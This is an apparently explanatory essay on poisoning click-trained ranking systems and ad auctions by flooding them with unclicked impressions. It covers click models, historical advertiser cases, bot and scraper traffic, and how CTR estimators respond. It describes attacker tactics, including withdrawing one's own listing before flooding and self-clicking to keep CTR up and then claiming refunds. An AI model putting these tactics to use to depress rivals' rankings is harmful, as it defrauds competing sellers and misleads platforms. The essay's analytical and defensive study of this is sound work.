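# Poisoning click-trained ranking models with impressions that are never clicked

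## What ranking systems infer when an item is shown and not clicked

Most large search engines, online shops and recommendation services use click records to help order their results. The operator logs which items appeared on users' screens and which ones users clicked, and a statistical model uses that log to estimate what people want. Data poisoning means feeding such a model false records to make its estimates wrong. The familiar kind uses fake clicks to push an item up. In another kind, which can be called impression flooding, someone arranges for a product to appear many times, to real or simulated visitors, without being clicked. The log then resembles that of a product people saw and did not want, and the model may rank it lower. How well this works depends on how the ranking system treats a missing click.

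### From a query to a log entry

Suppose a shopper searches for "desk lamp" in a shop's app. A ranking model scores the lamps in stock, and the server sends a list of twenty to her phone. She scrolls past the first twelve, goes back to tap the fourth, and leaves. The log now records the query, the time, a device identifier, the twenty lamps in order, which twelve appeared on her screen, and which one she tapped.

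An impression is one recorded showing of an item to a user, so this search produced twelve impressions, eleven of them unclicked. (Some researchers call the whole list one impression.) A lamp's click-through rate, or CTR, is its total clicks divided by its total impressions over many searches. People also use the term for the underlying probability that this ratio estimates. Clicking and scrolling past are both implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that a system treats as a sign of preference, whereas a star rating is explicit feedback because the user states the preference.

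An item's measured click-through rate (CTR) depends heavily on whether items a user never scrolled to count as impressions. *Beyond Independent Predictions* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports a week of logs from the Chinese shopping platform Taobao, covering about 142 million lists of twenty items each. Of the 2.84 billion items in those lists, 1.65 billion reached a screen and 35 million were clicked. The CTR is about 2.1% if only items that reached a screen count, and about 1.2% if everything the server sent counts. The second method would make the rates of items at the bottom of the lists misleadingly low, because many users never saw them.

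Finally, the system updates its estimates. A simple system recalculates each lamp's CTR. A more elaborate one treats every impression as a training example, labelled 1 if a click followed and 0 if not, and adjusts a model to predict the labels. The click model that Zhang and colleagues built for Taobao learns from such labels, and only from items that were shown on screen. The next person who searches for a desk lamp gets a list ordered by the new estimates, and the system logs her behaviour too.

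### What a missing click can mean

The label 0 suggests that the shopper considered the lamp and turned it down, but the record would be the same if she never looked at it on her screen, wanted only the price shown in the listing, or found a lamp in another shop. It would also be the same if there were no shopper, only a program collecting prices.

Researchers disagree about what an impression without a click means. Pérez Maurera, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues (2023), in *Impression-Aware Recommender Systems*, reviewed 43 papers on recommenders that use impressions. They found that 29 treated an impression without a click or other interaction as a sign of dislike, 13 as neutral and one as a sign of liking. Most of the papers assumed their interpretation, and only eleven tried to learn it from data.

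Some recent work is more careful about which non-clicks to use. *Contextual Visual Distinctiveness in Online Product Search* (2026) leaves searches without any click out of its analysis of product choice, reasoning that these shoppers have put off choosing and haven't judged particular items. This exclusion can discard most of the data. The Taobao lists drew one click for every four lists, so at least three quarters of them had no click. *UniScale* (2026) deals with feeds where clothes and electronics appear side by side. It warns that counting every unclicked item there as a negative example for search would add noise, so it keeps only those that resemble the clicked item. These are sensible modelling decisions, but they don't reveal what any given shopper had in mind.

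### Position bias and two models of clicking

The best-studied reason for a missing click is that the user never looked. Position bias is the tendency of users to click or not click an item because of its position, regardless of how well it suits them. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2006) describes an experiment in which volunteers searched with Google and some saw the top two results in reverse order. Expert judges rated the results separately. In the reversed condition, when the judges preferred the result shown second, the volunteers still clicked the top one 12 times out of 36 and the better one 9 times. Radlinski and Joachims also ran their own search engine for academic papers. Its users clicked the fifth result in about 5% of queries, but they clicked the fiftieth result more often than that when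 it appeared in first or second place.

To correct for this, researchers separate a click into two parts. Examination is whether the user looked at the item, as distinct from whether it was on the page. Attractiveness is the probability that she clicks once she has looked. The position-based model multiplies them:

P(click) = P(user examines the position) × attractiveness of the item

In the cascade model, by contrast, the user starts at the top, clicks the first item that attracts her and stops. She examines an item only if nothing above it attracted her, so the probability of examination is the product of (1 − attractiveness) over all the items higher up.

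Take three lamps with invented numbers, and 1,000 searches under each model.

| Lamp and position | Attractiveness | Examination, position-based | Clicks, position-based | Examination, cascade | Clicks, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.10 | 0.90 | 90 | 1.00 | 100 |
| B, second | 0.10 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.90 | 90 |
| C, third | 0.30 | 0.20 | 60 | 0.81 | 243 |

In the position-based example, lamp C is three times as attractive as lamp A but gets fewer clicks, so ranking by raw CTR would keep A on top. Dividing each lamp's CTR by the examination probability of its position recovers the true attractiveness and moves C to first place. In the cascade example, most shoppers reach the third lamp because the first two attract so few of them, so ranking by raw CTR would already put C first.

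The two models also treat a non-click differently. Under the position-based model each non-click could be a rejection or a failure to look, and the system has to split the blame. de Leon-Martinez, Kveton and Moro (2026), in *From Latent to Observable Position-Based Click Models in Carousel Interfaces*, set out the usual rule for doing so. Write e for the examination probability and a for the current estimate of attractiveness. After a non-click, the probability that the user would have liked the item but did not look is

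(1 − e)a / (1 − ea)

The new estimate of attractiveness is the average over all the item's impressions, counting a click as 1 and a non-click as this fraction. For lamp A in first place, the fraction is 0.01/0.91, or about 0.01, far below its current estimate of 0.10. For lamp C in third place, it is 0.24/0.94, or about 0.26, not much below its current estimate of 0.30. So a non-click lowers an item's estimate most in positions where the system assigns a high probability that people look.

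The cascade model is less ambiguous about items that weren't clicked. *Optimizing Ranking Systems Online as Bandits* (2021) explains that if the shopper clicks lamp B, A counts as a negative example and B as a positive one. Lamp C counts as neither, since the shopper is assumed to have stopped before reaching it. If she clicks nothing, the model implies that she examined and rejected all three lamps, so the visit counts against the whole list. *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) relaxes this assumption by allowing customers to leave partway down the list. It assumes that the platform can see where a customer left, which is plausible on a phone that shows one or two products at a time.

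Neither model accurately describes how people browse. The cascade model allows at most one click per list, as *Cascading Bandits* (2015) notes, and real users often make several. The position-based model needs the probability that a user examines each rank, which a click log does not contain. *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* (Aslanyan and Porwal, 2018) inferred these probabilities for eBay from about 40,000 cases in which the same item had appeared at two different ranks for the same query and been clicked at only one. On the website, examination declined smoothly with rank. On mobile it dipped near rank 25, recovered at 40, dipped again around 65 and recovered at 80. The app loaded results forty at a time, and shoppers seem to have hurried through the end of each batch. These estimates are not based on a randomised experiment, and an older method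 applied to similar data gave generally higher values.

Inferences from non-clicks can also go wrong when the page is not a single list. Streaming services use carousels, rows of items that the user swipes sideways. Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026), in *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, analysed eye-tracking records of 87 people choosing films from such a page. If the position-based model were right, position should not affect clicks among items that people had looked at, but it did. de Leon-Martinez and colleagues, using the same recordings, found that a model could predict clicks well while being wrong about where people had looked. The recordings cover only about 2,400 film choices in a laboratory, so I would not rely on the exact numbers, but a model can clearly fit the click log well and still misinterpret non-clicks.

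### Why non-clicks stay in the calculation

A non-click is poor evidence, but a ranking system still needs to count non-clicks to measure how often people click an item when it is shown. Suppose two lamps have 20 clicks each, the first from 100 impressions and the second from 10,000. Their CTRs are 20% and 0.2%, but a system that counts only clicks cannot tell them apart. Worse, it would favour whatever the shop already shows most, because an item on more screens collects more clicks even if few people care for it.

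Pérez Maurera and colleagues describe an image search service that handles this with a short formula. For each query and image it computes

score = log[(clicks + α) / (impressions × average CTR + α)]

The average CTR is taken over the whole service, so the denominator is roughly the number of clicks an average image would have received from the same number of impressions. The constant α stabilizes the score when there is little data. With an average CTR of 2% and α set to 1, the first lamp scores log(21/3), about 1.9. The second lamp has the same number of clicks but scores log(21/201), about −2.3, because it has more impressions.

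Training only on clicks partly avoids this problem. Aslanyan and Porwal trained rankers for eBay with an objective that sums only over clicked items and gives more weight to clicks in positions where few people look. They reasoned that a shopper who clicks an item must have seen it, while one who doesn't click may not have. They also excluded queries with no clicks from the training data. Non-clicks still affect the ranking indirectly, because moving a clicked item up moves its unclicked neighbours down.

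### The attack

In impression flooding, an attacker uses software or paid people to create fake sessions, which are visits or queries made to influence the operator's log. The target product appears in these sessions, but nobody clicks it. The attacker cannot edit the log or erase real customers' clicks, but he can increase the target's impressions without adding clicks. If the system accepts the new impressions as genuine, its estimate of the product falls. The attacker may be a competing seller, or an advertiser who wants a rival's ads to look unpopular.

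Golrezaei and colleagues mathematically model a platform where some customers are fake and the platform cannot tell which. A fake customer may click a product to raise its rank or withhold clicks to lower it. The model does not document real attacks, but it gives the attacker roughly the abilities a real one would have. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) studies a much stronger attacker, who intercepts every user's feedback and can turn a real click into a non-click before the ranking system receives it. A proof that this attacker succeeds does not show that someone who can only add unclicked sessions would succeed too.

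Click fraud inflates the number of clicks, the numerator of the click-through rate. In advertising, it usually means false clicks that cost an advertiser money or earn a website owner a fee. In product search, click farms hire people to click a client's product until it rises in the rankings. Golrezaei and colleagues cite press reports of Amazon sellers paying $10,000 a month to companies that promise top positions. Fake reviews appear on the product page, where shoppers and moderators can read them. Fake purchases require an account, a payment and often a parcel.

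An unclicked impression requires none of this and leaves very little to inspect. It is also the most common kind of log entry. At Taobao, about 98% of impressions ended without a click, so a single false unclicked impression looks like nearly all the other entries.

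## How unclicked impressions are produced, and the cases on record

Any program that loads a page of search results and clicks nothing adds an unclicked impression to every item on the page. Many such programs belong to people with no interest in anyone's rank. The fullest public accounts come from search advertising, where advertisers could see their own impression counts and lost money when the counts jumped.

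Impression spam comes from requests for web pages that a user never sees, or that give advertisers little or no value for their money, according to *Online Advertising Fraud* (Daswani, Mysen and colleagues, 2008), a chapter written with Google's Ad Traffic Quality Team. Impression flooding is one deliberate form of impression spam.

### Motives, and the lack of one

An advertiser can gain from making a rival's ad look unpopular because Google does not rank search ads by price alone. Daswani and colleagues explain that from 2002, Google gave each slot to the advertiser with the highest bid multiplied by predicted CTR, though other factors also counted. Suppose one lamp shop bids $1.00 per click with a predicted CTR of 4%, and another bids $1.50 with 2%. The first scores 4 cents per impression and the second 3 cents, so the first shop gets the better slot. If Google's prediction for the first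 shop falls to 2%, its score drops to 2 cents, and it has to bid more than $1.50 to get the slot back.

Unclicked impressions can also hide click fraud. Some website owners click the ads on their own sites to collect the fee. An unusually high CTR can give them away, and Daswani and colleagues note that these owners may generate unclicked impressions to bring it down to an ordinary level. Other ads on the page receive the extra impressions without the extra clicks, so they could lose rank even though nobody targeted them. Some advertisers pay per thousand impressions, which also gives site owners a direct reason to fake impressions.

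Much automated traffic has no such purpose. Crawlers copy pages for an index, scrapers collect their contents, and rank trackers repeat a query to see where a customer's site appears. In 2007, website owners worried about programs from Ask.com and Snap.com that loaded ads while taking screenshots of pages. A Google representative replied that its system already accounted for them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AdSense Accounts for Bots Like Ask.com and Snap.com* (2007). Adalytics, which studies how ads are delivered, found ads going to bots that openly identify themselves and run in data centres. It counted millions of such impressions, from thousands of advertisers, passing through Google's ad server for publishers.

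### Richard Leino's web hosting ad

The most detailed case on record is that of Richard Leino, founder of a small company, WebsiteMaven.com, who advertised on Google searches for "web hosting". ClickZ reported his case in *Impression Spam Worries Google Advertisers*. A MediaPost notice with the same title (2005) links to the article and dates it to February 24, 2005.

Over ten months, Leino saw several bursts in which impressions rose to more than ten times their daily average. In the worst, a term that typically drew 8,000 impressions a day drew over 100,000 in twelve hours, about 25 times the usual rate. A burst could undo his good CTR within hours, and he then had to pay more per click to return to the top. He put his total loss at $1,000 to $2,000, counting the higher prices and the business he may have lost while his ad was lower down. This was five to ten percent of his revenue for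 the period, which implies revenue of about $20,000.

Industry observers suspected that a competitor would withdraw his own ad, search the keyword many times, and then put the ad back, so that only the other advertisers' CTRs fell. ClickZ presents this as speculation and names no culprit. The best evidence that the impressions were false is Leino's account of Google's response. He said Google first told him it could do nothing, but erased the false impressions a few months later, after which his CTR improved. This suggests that Google did not regard them as genuine searches, but it doesn't show who made them or why, and Leino is the only source for it.

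Salar Kamangar, Google's director of product management, defined impression spam as impressions generated outside normal search activity, whether deliberately or not. He called the overall effect minimal and expected no increase, because Google had an automated system for spotting unusual numbers of impressions without clicks. Leino disagreed with "minimal", but Kamangar was describing the effect across all of Google's advertisers, and an effect that is negligible at that scale can still cost one small firm a tenth of its revenue.

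The case also depended on Google's use of CTR to rank ads. Its competitor Overture did not rank paid listings by CTR, so the same burst of searches would not have moved an ad there. Lisa Wehr, who ran a search marketing firm, told ClickZ that impression spam would disappear if Google dropped CTR from its ranking. Kamangar defended CTR, saying it put relevant ads in front of users and stopped advertisers from dominating a narrow field just by paying more.

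### Other advertisers' reports

Three weeks before the Leino story, The Register's *Botnets strangle Google Adwords campaigns* (2005) carried a similar account from Clickrisk, a company that sold protection against click fraud. One client's steady CTR had dropped to zero for no apparent reason. Clickrisk said it traced the cause to a network of open proxies in China, machines that pass on other people's web traffic. Google at that time automatically disabled keywords whose CTR fell too low, so a successful flood could remove an ad altogether. An advertiser who lost a keyword this way had to delete every campaign containing it and build a new one.

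Clickrisk thought the attack might be widespread, but it had a service to sell, and The Register noted that the scale was unclear. A proxy's location is also weak evidence of who is using it. The drop to zero is odd too, because extra impressions can push a click-through rate close to zero but not all the way while customers keep clicking. Either Clickrisk rounded the figure or the clicks had also stopped, which a flood of impressions would not by itself explain.

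Others in the trade had seen little of it. Search Engine Watch's *Impression Spam A Problem For Google Ads?* replied to the ClickZ story that marketers rarely raised the issue and complained more often about losing keywords because too few people searched for them. Gordon Brott, who might have been expected to play up the danger because his company also sold click-fraud detection, told ClickZ that impression spam was far less widespread than click fraud, though he expected it to grow.

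Advertisers' forum posts from these years show how hard it was to tell an attack from ordinary events. In *Unusually high number of impressions*, eshark (2005) described a keyword that normally drew about 1,500 impressions a day with a CTR of 2%. One morning it had 2,600 impressions by nine o'clock and a CTR of about 0.1%. Other posters suspected a competitor. A representative of Google's ad service suggested that the subject might have been in the news, and recalled what happened when a women's magazine put Britney Spears on its cover. Impressions for an advertiser selling subscriptions rose by 1,000% that day, and the CTR plummeted, because people wanted to see the cover, not subscribe. These were genuine searches, but the advertiser's report would have looked much the same under an attack. eshark had seen nothing relevant in the news and still thought an attack more plausible. Impressions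 returned to normal later that day, and the thread ends without an official explanation from Google.

Another advertiser in the same discussion reported that one keyword went overnight from thousands of impressions a day with a CTR of 3% to millions with a CTR of 0.01%. He blamed a partner site that displayed Google's search ads to people who had not searched for anything. If he was right, his ad received far more unclicked impressions than Leino's, and the site was probably trying to earn money from ads, not to affect his rank.

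A year later, charliemunger (2006) reported in *Click fraud is one thing. Impressions fraud anyone?* two six-hour periods in which impressions on one keyword rose by 2,000% with no difference in clicks. He or she also wrote that the CTR did not change, but if clicks stayed level, it should have fallen by about 95%.

The most expensive episode appears in MediaPost's *Is Impression Fraud More Dangerous Than Click Fraud?*, a commentary from an advertising agency, apparently written in early 2007. Searches for a client's trademarked brand names produced 1,300% more impressions than before. The CTR fell by 95% and the price per click rose by 775%. Fourteen times as many impressions would have lowered the CTR by about 93% if clicks had stayed constant, so a 95% fall means the client also lost roughly 30% of its clicks. A lower position on the page could explain that loss, but so could other causes.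 The agency blamed an affiliate, a partner paid to bring in customers, that was bidding on the same brand names. Google disagreed and considered the price increase justified. The agency couldn't check because Google did not give it access to the impression logs.

The same commentary describes a day when Google reported a technical issue with its ad system, and the agency's clients saw impressions rise 30% above expectations and CTRs fall by 22%. Adding 30% more impressions and no clicks would lower CTR by 23%, so the drop is close to what extra unclicked impressions alone would produce. The agency wondered whether the cause was something deeper than a technical fault, but a fault is enough to explain the numbers.

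None of these accounts includes a controlled test, in which someone floods one of two comparable ads with impressions and shows that only that ad loses rank. The advertisers noticed a jump in impressions and inferred the cause. Their accounts are credible evidence of the jump, and in some cases of the higher prices that followed, but much weaker evidence that a competitor was involved. The cases are also about twenty years old. Google now says in *Prevent invalid clicks and impressions* that it analyses all ad clicks and impressions for invalid traffic, so Leino's experience in 2004 is not a good guide to how easily the same flood would succeed today.

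### A case from unpaid search

Fewer cases are on record outside advertising. In *Can Very High Impressions and 0% Organic CTR Impact our SEO Rankings?*, plumrocket1 asked a forum of search marketers for help after a company's website had two months of poor sales. On August 18, 2018, the site had started appearing in Google's unpaid results for "free facebook login", a query the company had never tracked. It received 258,000 impressions and 50 clicks, a CTR of about 0.02%, and 233,000 of the impressions came from the Philippines. Traffic to the site had fallen by about 10%.

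The poster suspected sabotage but admitted it could be coincidence, and there are good reasons to think it was. People who type "free facebook login" presumably want Facebook, so they would skip any other company's page anyway. The impressions began on the day that, according to the poster, Google launched a search update, which could have started showing the page for a new query and lowered it for others. A marketer who replied doubted that a poor CTR on one query could reduce traffic across a whole site by 10%. The post doesn't give the site's rank for its important queries before and after the jump, so it can't show an effect on ranking.

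The case also did not involve a marketplace. The press reports about Amazon that Golrezaei and colleagues cite concern payments for top positions, not floods of unclicked impressions. Applying the advertising cases to product search therefore requires assuming that a shop's ranking system responds to CTR roughly as Google's ad auction did.

### Floods that nobody intended

The data are much better for automated impressions that have no hostile purpose. They come mostly from Search Console, a free service where Google shows website owners how often their pages appeared in its results and how often people clicked on them.

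Until September 2025, anyone could get a hundred Google results on one page instead of the usual ten by adding "num=100" to the search address. Rank trackers relied on this, so a tool looking for one customer's site would load up to 99 other listings, including some that almost no human searcher would reach. A poster in the charliemunger thread had pointed out the same effect for ads in 2006, when another advertiser couldn't understand why ads far down the results had occasional busy days.

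Google then stopped honouring the instruction, and reported impressions fell. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Impressions Drop Impact With Google Blocking Bots* (2025) reports that Tyler Gargula, a search specialist, found lower impressions at 87.7% of about 320 sites, and that Serge Bezborodov found a drop of roughly 25% in a week across 1,000 sites. In Gargula's data, sites appeared on the third page or beyond for fewer queries, and in the top three or on the first page for more, as one would expect if machines had been loading the deep results.

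The drop is well documented, but its cause is less certain. Goodwin, in *77% of sites lost keyword visibility after Google removed num=100*, says only that rank trackers and scrapers may have been inflating the old figures. Google's only statement, published in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Kinda Comments On Search Console Impressions Dip* (2025), was that it does not formally support the instruction. The 25% figure is also a poor estimate of how many impressions came from machines, because some people had presumably chosen to see a hundred results and their impressions of low-ranked results vanished too. Rank trackers were also already working on ways to continue.

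Google's *Data anomalies in Search Console* discloses that a logging error made impression counts inaccurate from May 13, 2025 until April 27, 2026, and warns that counts may fall now that the error is fixed. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Fixed The 50 Week Data Logging Issue* (2026) adds that Google will not correct the old figures. Because the error ran for fifty weeks, it is unlikely to explain a sudden fall in the middle of that period, but it makes the measured size of the fall unreliable.

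For impression flooding, the important question is whether the vanished impressions had ever affected rankings. *Google Removes &num=100 Parameter*, published by Gargula's employer, LOCOMOTIVE Agency, treats the change as a reporting change, in which a site's average position appears to improve because the deep, artificial impressions no longer enter the average. Google may well have kept scrapers out of its ranking data all along. The September change could have served as a natural experiment, since sites that lost the most false impressions should have risen if those impressions had been holding them down, but the published counts do not test for this.

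Court filings suggest even larger volumes. In its *Complaint* (2025), Reddit accuses three companies that sell scraping services of disguising their programs as regular people and fetching almost three billion Google result pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025, or about 210 million a day. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Sued SerpApi Over Scraping Search Results* (2025) reports that Google has also sued one of the three. If Reddit's allegation is even roughly right, the firms loaded far more pages in a day than every burst in the advertising cases combined, for customers who wanted the text and had no reason to click.

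AI assistants are a newer source of unclicked impressions. According to Search Engine Land, the analyst Jason Packer found searches from ChatGPT in website owners' Search Console reports. OpenAI said that only a small number of queries had leaked. Packer and a colleague suspect that such searches helped widen the gap many sites had noticed between rising impressions and falling clicks, according to TechSpot. Yesilyurt (2025), in *How I Accidentally Triggered 125K Google Impressions*, attributes 125,000 impressions of his own site to searches by language models. *Yes, Go On* sorts sixteen months of queries from one site into seven kinds, including rank-tracker checks, prompts from AI agents and fragments of human conversation. The fragments appear because Google's conversational search, AI Mode, treats every message as a new search, so a user who types "yes" creates impressions for whatever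 pages the next answer cites.

These reports concern web search and give no measurements of AI agents that shop. An agent asked to find a desk lamp might read a list of twenty and open one, leaving nineteen unclicked, or take the prices from the list and open none. This could lower the ranking of the unclicked lamps only if the shop counts a page loaded by software as an impression.

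## What the flood does to an estimated click-through rate

If a ranking system counts false impressions as real, an attacker who adds m unclicked impressions to an item with c clicks in n impressions changes its simple CTR from c/n to c/(n + m). Dividing the CTR by f takes (f − 1)n false impressions. Halving it therefore takes as many as the item already has, and cutting it to a tenth takes nine times that number. The number of clicks doesn't affect the fraction lost, so if a popular lamp and an unpopular one have the same number of impressions, the same number of false ones will reduce their CTRs by the same fraction.

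The damage therefore depends on how much history the system includes in n. Suppose an ad gets 8,000 impressions a day, as Leino's keyword did, and has an assumed CTR of 2%, or 160 clicks a day. Someone then adds 100,000 false impressions in one day. A system that uses only that day's data computes a CTR of 160/108,000, or about 0.15%. One that uses the last 30 days, including the day of the flood, computes 4,800/340,000, or about 1.41%.

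*An Analysis of Selection Bias Issue for Online Advertising* (2022) describes an experiment with a two-week window, which falls between these extremes and would give an estimate of 1.06% here. The experiment also kept a separate ratio for each site and each position on the page. A flood on one site then doesn't change the ad's estimates for other sites, but each ratio is calculated from fewer impressions, so the attacker needs fewer false ones to change it.

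### Rank and price in an ad auction

In an auction that scores ads by bid times CTR, a lower CTR estimate can both lower an ad's rank and raise its price per click. *Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions* (2024) explains that, with a single slot, the winner pays the runner-up's score divided by the winner's own CTR for each click.

Suppose the flooded ad belongs to a shop that bids $1.00 with an estimated CTR of 2%, for a score of 2 cents per impression. A rival bids $0.80 with a CTR of 1.5%, for a score of 1.2 cents. The shop wins and pays 1.2 cents divided by 2%, or $0.60 per click. The 100,000 false impressions then lower the shop's estimate but not the rival's.

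| History used | Shop's estimated CTR | Shop's score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | 2% | 2.00 cents | Wins, pays $0.60 per click |
| 30 days | 1.41% | 1.41 cents | Wins, pays $0.85 per click |
| 14 days | 1.06% | 1.06 cents | Loses the slot unless it bids over $1.14 |
| 1 day | 0.15% | 0.15 cents | Loses the slot unless it bids over $8.10 |

In the 30-day case, the shop keeps the slot but pays 42% more for the same customers. The extra 25 cents on each of 4,800 clicks comes to $1,200 by the time the false impressions leave the window. That is 1.2 cents per false impression, which equals the runner-up's score for a reason the theory below explains. A one-day window does much more harm but for a shorter time, at least if the ad keeps appearing after it loses rank.

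Some systems correct CTR for an ad's position, which can change the effect of a flood. Google says in *Things you should know about Ads Quality* that it allows for an ad's position when it uses the ad's CTR to judge quality. In *Efficient Ranking in Sponsored Search*, Lahaie and McAfee correct Yahoo's data for position bias by dividing clicks by the product of searches and a position effect. If a low position has an effect of 0.2, then 100,000 false impressions there add only 20,000 to the denominator. The same flood adds 100,000 in a position with an effect of 1.

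Advertisers also cannot see the auction's estimate directly. Google shows them a Quality Score, which has expected CTR as one of its three components, but *About Quality Score for Search campaigns* says the score is a diagnostic tool and not an input to the auction. A drop in the score after a suspicious burst of impressions would be a useful clue, but it would not measure how much rank the ad lost.

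### New items and priors

A lamp with no clicks in its first ten impressions may still be a good lamp. To avoid writing it off, a system can begin with a prior, an assumption about an item's CTR before there is any evidence on that item. A common choice is the beta distribution. Beta(2, 98) has a mean of 2% and acts like an imaginary record of 2 clicks in 100 impressions. The system adds the item's real record to it:

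estimated CTR = (2 + clicks) / (100 + impressions)

Lahaie and McAfee write the same estimate as a weighted average. If the prior is worth n imaginary impressions and the item has m real ones, the item's observed CTR gets weight m/(n + m) and the prior mean gets the rest. With no data, every item has the same estimate and the auction ranks by bid alone.

Under this prior, 1,000 false impressions lower the estimated click-through rate of a new lamp with 2 clicks in 100 impressions from 4/200, or 2%, to 4/1,200, or 0.33%. An established lamp with 2,000 clicks in 100,000 impressions also starts at 2%, but the same flood lowers its rate only to 2,002/101,100, or 1.98%. The attacker would need about half a million false impressions to lower it to 0.33%.

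The prior gives the new lamp some protection, since without it the lamp's CTR would have fallen to 0.18%. But a prior worth 100 impressions protects an item only as much as 100 real impressions would. With a prior worth 10,000 impressions at the same mean, the new lamp's estimate would fall only to 1.82%, but a good product's estimate would also rise more slowly. A lamp that earned 60 clicks in its first 1,000 genuine impressions would get an estimate of about 2.4%, against 5.6% with the weaker prior.

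Another way to make the ranking less sensitive is to raise CTR to a power. Lahaie and Pennock (2007), in *Revenue Analysis of a Family of Ranking Rules for Keyword Auctions*, study scores of the form

score = CTR^q × bid

At q = 1 this is Google's rule, and at q = 0 it is Yahoo's old rule of ranking by bid alone. Lahaie and McAfee argue for values below 1 because CTR estimates are uncertain. They estimated the best q for each of 200 keywords from Yahoo's logs for June 2010. It averaged 0.64 for keywords with fewer than 180 clicks in the month and 0.78 for busier ones.

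Lahaie and McAfee were not addressing fraud, but lowering q, the exponent on CTR, would also reduce a flood's effect on an ad's score. If an attacker halves an ad's CTR, its score falls by a factor of 2 when q = 1, 1.72 when q = 0.78 and 1.56 when q = 0.64. A lower q also reduces the reward for ads that people prefer. Lahaie and McAfee's values may not suit a working auction, because they fitted q to raw click ratios, while Yahoo ranked ads by machine-learned predictions.

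### Why an attacker removes his own listing

An attacker's false searches also lower the CTR of his own item if it appears in them. If all the items on the page have the same number of earlier impressions, he gains nothing, because each CTR falls by the same factor and the order stays the same. The price per click in the simple auction also stays the same, because the runner-up's score and the winner's CTR fall by the same factor.

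An item that was not on the page keeps its old estimate. Suppose three lamps have 8,000 impressions each, and the seller of lamp C withdraws it before running 12,000 searches.

| Lamp | CTR before | CTR after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 0.80% |
| B | 1.6% | 0.64% |
| C, withdrawn | 1.0% | 1.00% |

When lamp C returns, its seller moves from last place to first without any new clicks. Observers speculating about the bursts on Google described this method to ClickZ. The arithmetic makes their suspicion plausible, but a scraper that happened to run while a competitor's ad was off would produce the same result.

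The attacker doesn't need to withdraw his own item if it has a much longer history than the target. Suppose an established lamp has a CTR of 1% over 80,000 impressions, and a newcomer has 2% over 8,000. After 20,000 false searches that show both, the established lamp's CTR is 0.80% and the newcomer's is 0.57%. An established seller can therefore hold back a better new product even if his own appears on every flooded page. Ordinary scraping that treats all sellers alike would create the same bias against newcomers if the shop counted those impressions.

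*Pay-Per-Percentage of Impressions* (Goodman, 2005) lists subtler ways for an advertiser to keep his own ad out of the flood of false searches. He can advertise on some keywords for a product and flood others. If a rival's ad for "camera" also appears on longer searches containing that word, he can search for odd phrases that contain it but don't match his own ad. He can exclude South Dakota from his campaign and send the false searches through servers there. If his web page is already the top unpaid result for a term, he can skip advertising on that term.

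Goodman introduces these methods for ads sold by the impression, where an attacker aims to use up a rival's budget. They would lower the rival's estimated CTR elsewhere only if the search engine pools the data. For example, a flood of impressions from South Dakota doesn't change the estimate for Ohio if the search engine keeps the two states' data separate.

Goodman also notes that the attacker can leave his own ad on the page and click it now and then. In the example above, the seller of lamp C would need 120 clicks in 12,000 false searches to hold his CTR at 1%. At $0.60 a click, this would cost $72. Goodman adds that the attacker could then report these clicks as fraudulent and demand a refund. If the search engine refunded him but left the clicks in its CTR estimate, he would have kept up his CTR for free.

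### Four ways of averaging

The ratio over 30 days is one kind of estimator. *Click Fraud Resistant Methods for Learning Click-Through Rates* (Immorlica, Jain and colleagues, 2005) compares four. A time window covers the last day or month. An impression window covers a fixed number of the most recent impressions. A click window goes back until it has a fixed number of clicks, then divides that number by the impressions since then. Exponential discounting uses the whole history but gives the i-th most recent impression the weight e^(−αi), so older impressions count less.

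All four fit one formula. Write x = 1 for an impression with a click and x = 0 for one without, and let δ be the weight of each impression:

estimated CTR = (sum of x × δ + γ) / (sum of δ + γ)

The weight δ can decrease with the time, the number of impressions or the number of clicks since the impression. The small constant γ keeps the estimate above zero because the auction divides by it. For a new advertiser, Immorlica and colleagues assume an invented click history, often at the system's average CTR.

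Without a flood, all four estimators settle close to the true CTR if their memory is long enough, but a flood makes their estimates differ. The estimates below are for the 2% ad just after a burst of 100,000 false impressions, with γ set to zero. The short version of each estimator has a memory of about one day's normal traffic, and the long version about 30 days'.

| Estimator | Short memory | Long memory | False impressions lose their effect |
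|---|---|---|---|
| Time window, 1 or 30 days | 0.15% | 1.41% | When the period has passed |
| Impression window, 8,000 or 240,000 | 0% | 1.17% | After that many new impressions |
| Click window, 160 or 4,800 | 0.15% | 1.41% | After that many new clicks |
| Discounting, α = 1/8,000 or 1/240,000 | Almost 0% | 1.32% | Gradually, with new impressions |

The impression window does worst because false impressions push out genuine ones. In the long version, 100,000 older impressions leave the calculation, along with about 2,000 clicks. In the short version, nothing genuine remains. Discounting has a similar weakness, because each new impression reduces the weight of every old click. The attacker needs ln(f)/α false impressions to divide a discounted estimate by f, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 3.3 times as many as halving it, compared with nine times as many for a plain ratio.

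Time and click windows give the same figures immediately after the burst but recover differently. A time window drops the burst after a fixed period even if nobody sees the ad, though it may then contain very little data. A click window recovers only as customers click, and they are less likely to click an ad that has just lost its place on the page.

### What "fraud resistant" means

Immorlica and colleagues prefer the click window because they were worried about fake clicks meant to run up an advertiser's bill. In an auction that ranks ads by bid times CTR, a fake click costs the advertiser money at once but also raises his estimated CTR, which makes later clicks cheaper. Depending on the estimator, the saving may cancel the cost, and then the fake click does little harm.

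Their definition of fraud resistance compares two sequences of n impressions. In the honest sequence, every impression has the same fixed chance of a click. In the other, an adversary has inserted up to εn impressions and decided which of them to click. An estimator is fraud resistant if the adversary cannot raise the advertiser's average payment per impression by more than an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows. The adversary may know the whole sequence in advance, including what later users will do.

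Their Theorem 1 proves that click-based estimators meet this standard when γ is zero and the weights fall off fast enough. An estimator is click-based if an impression's weight depends only on the number of later clicks. A finite click window qualifies.

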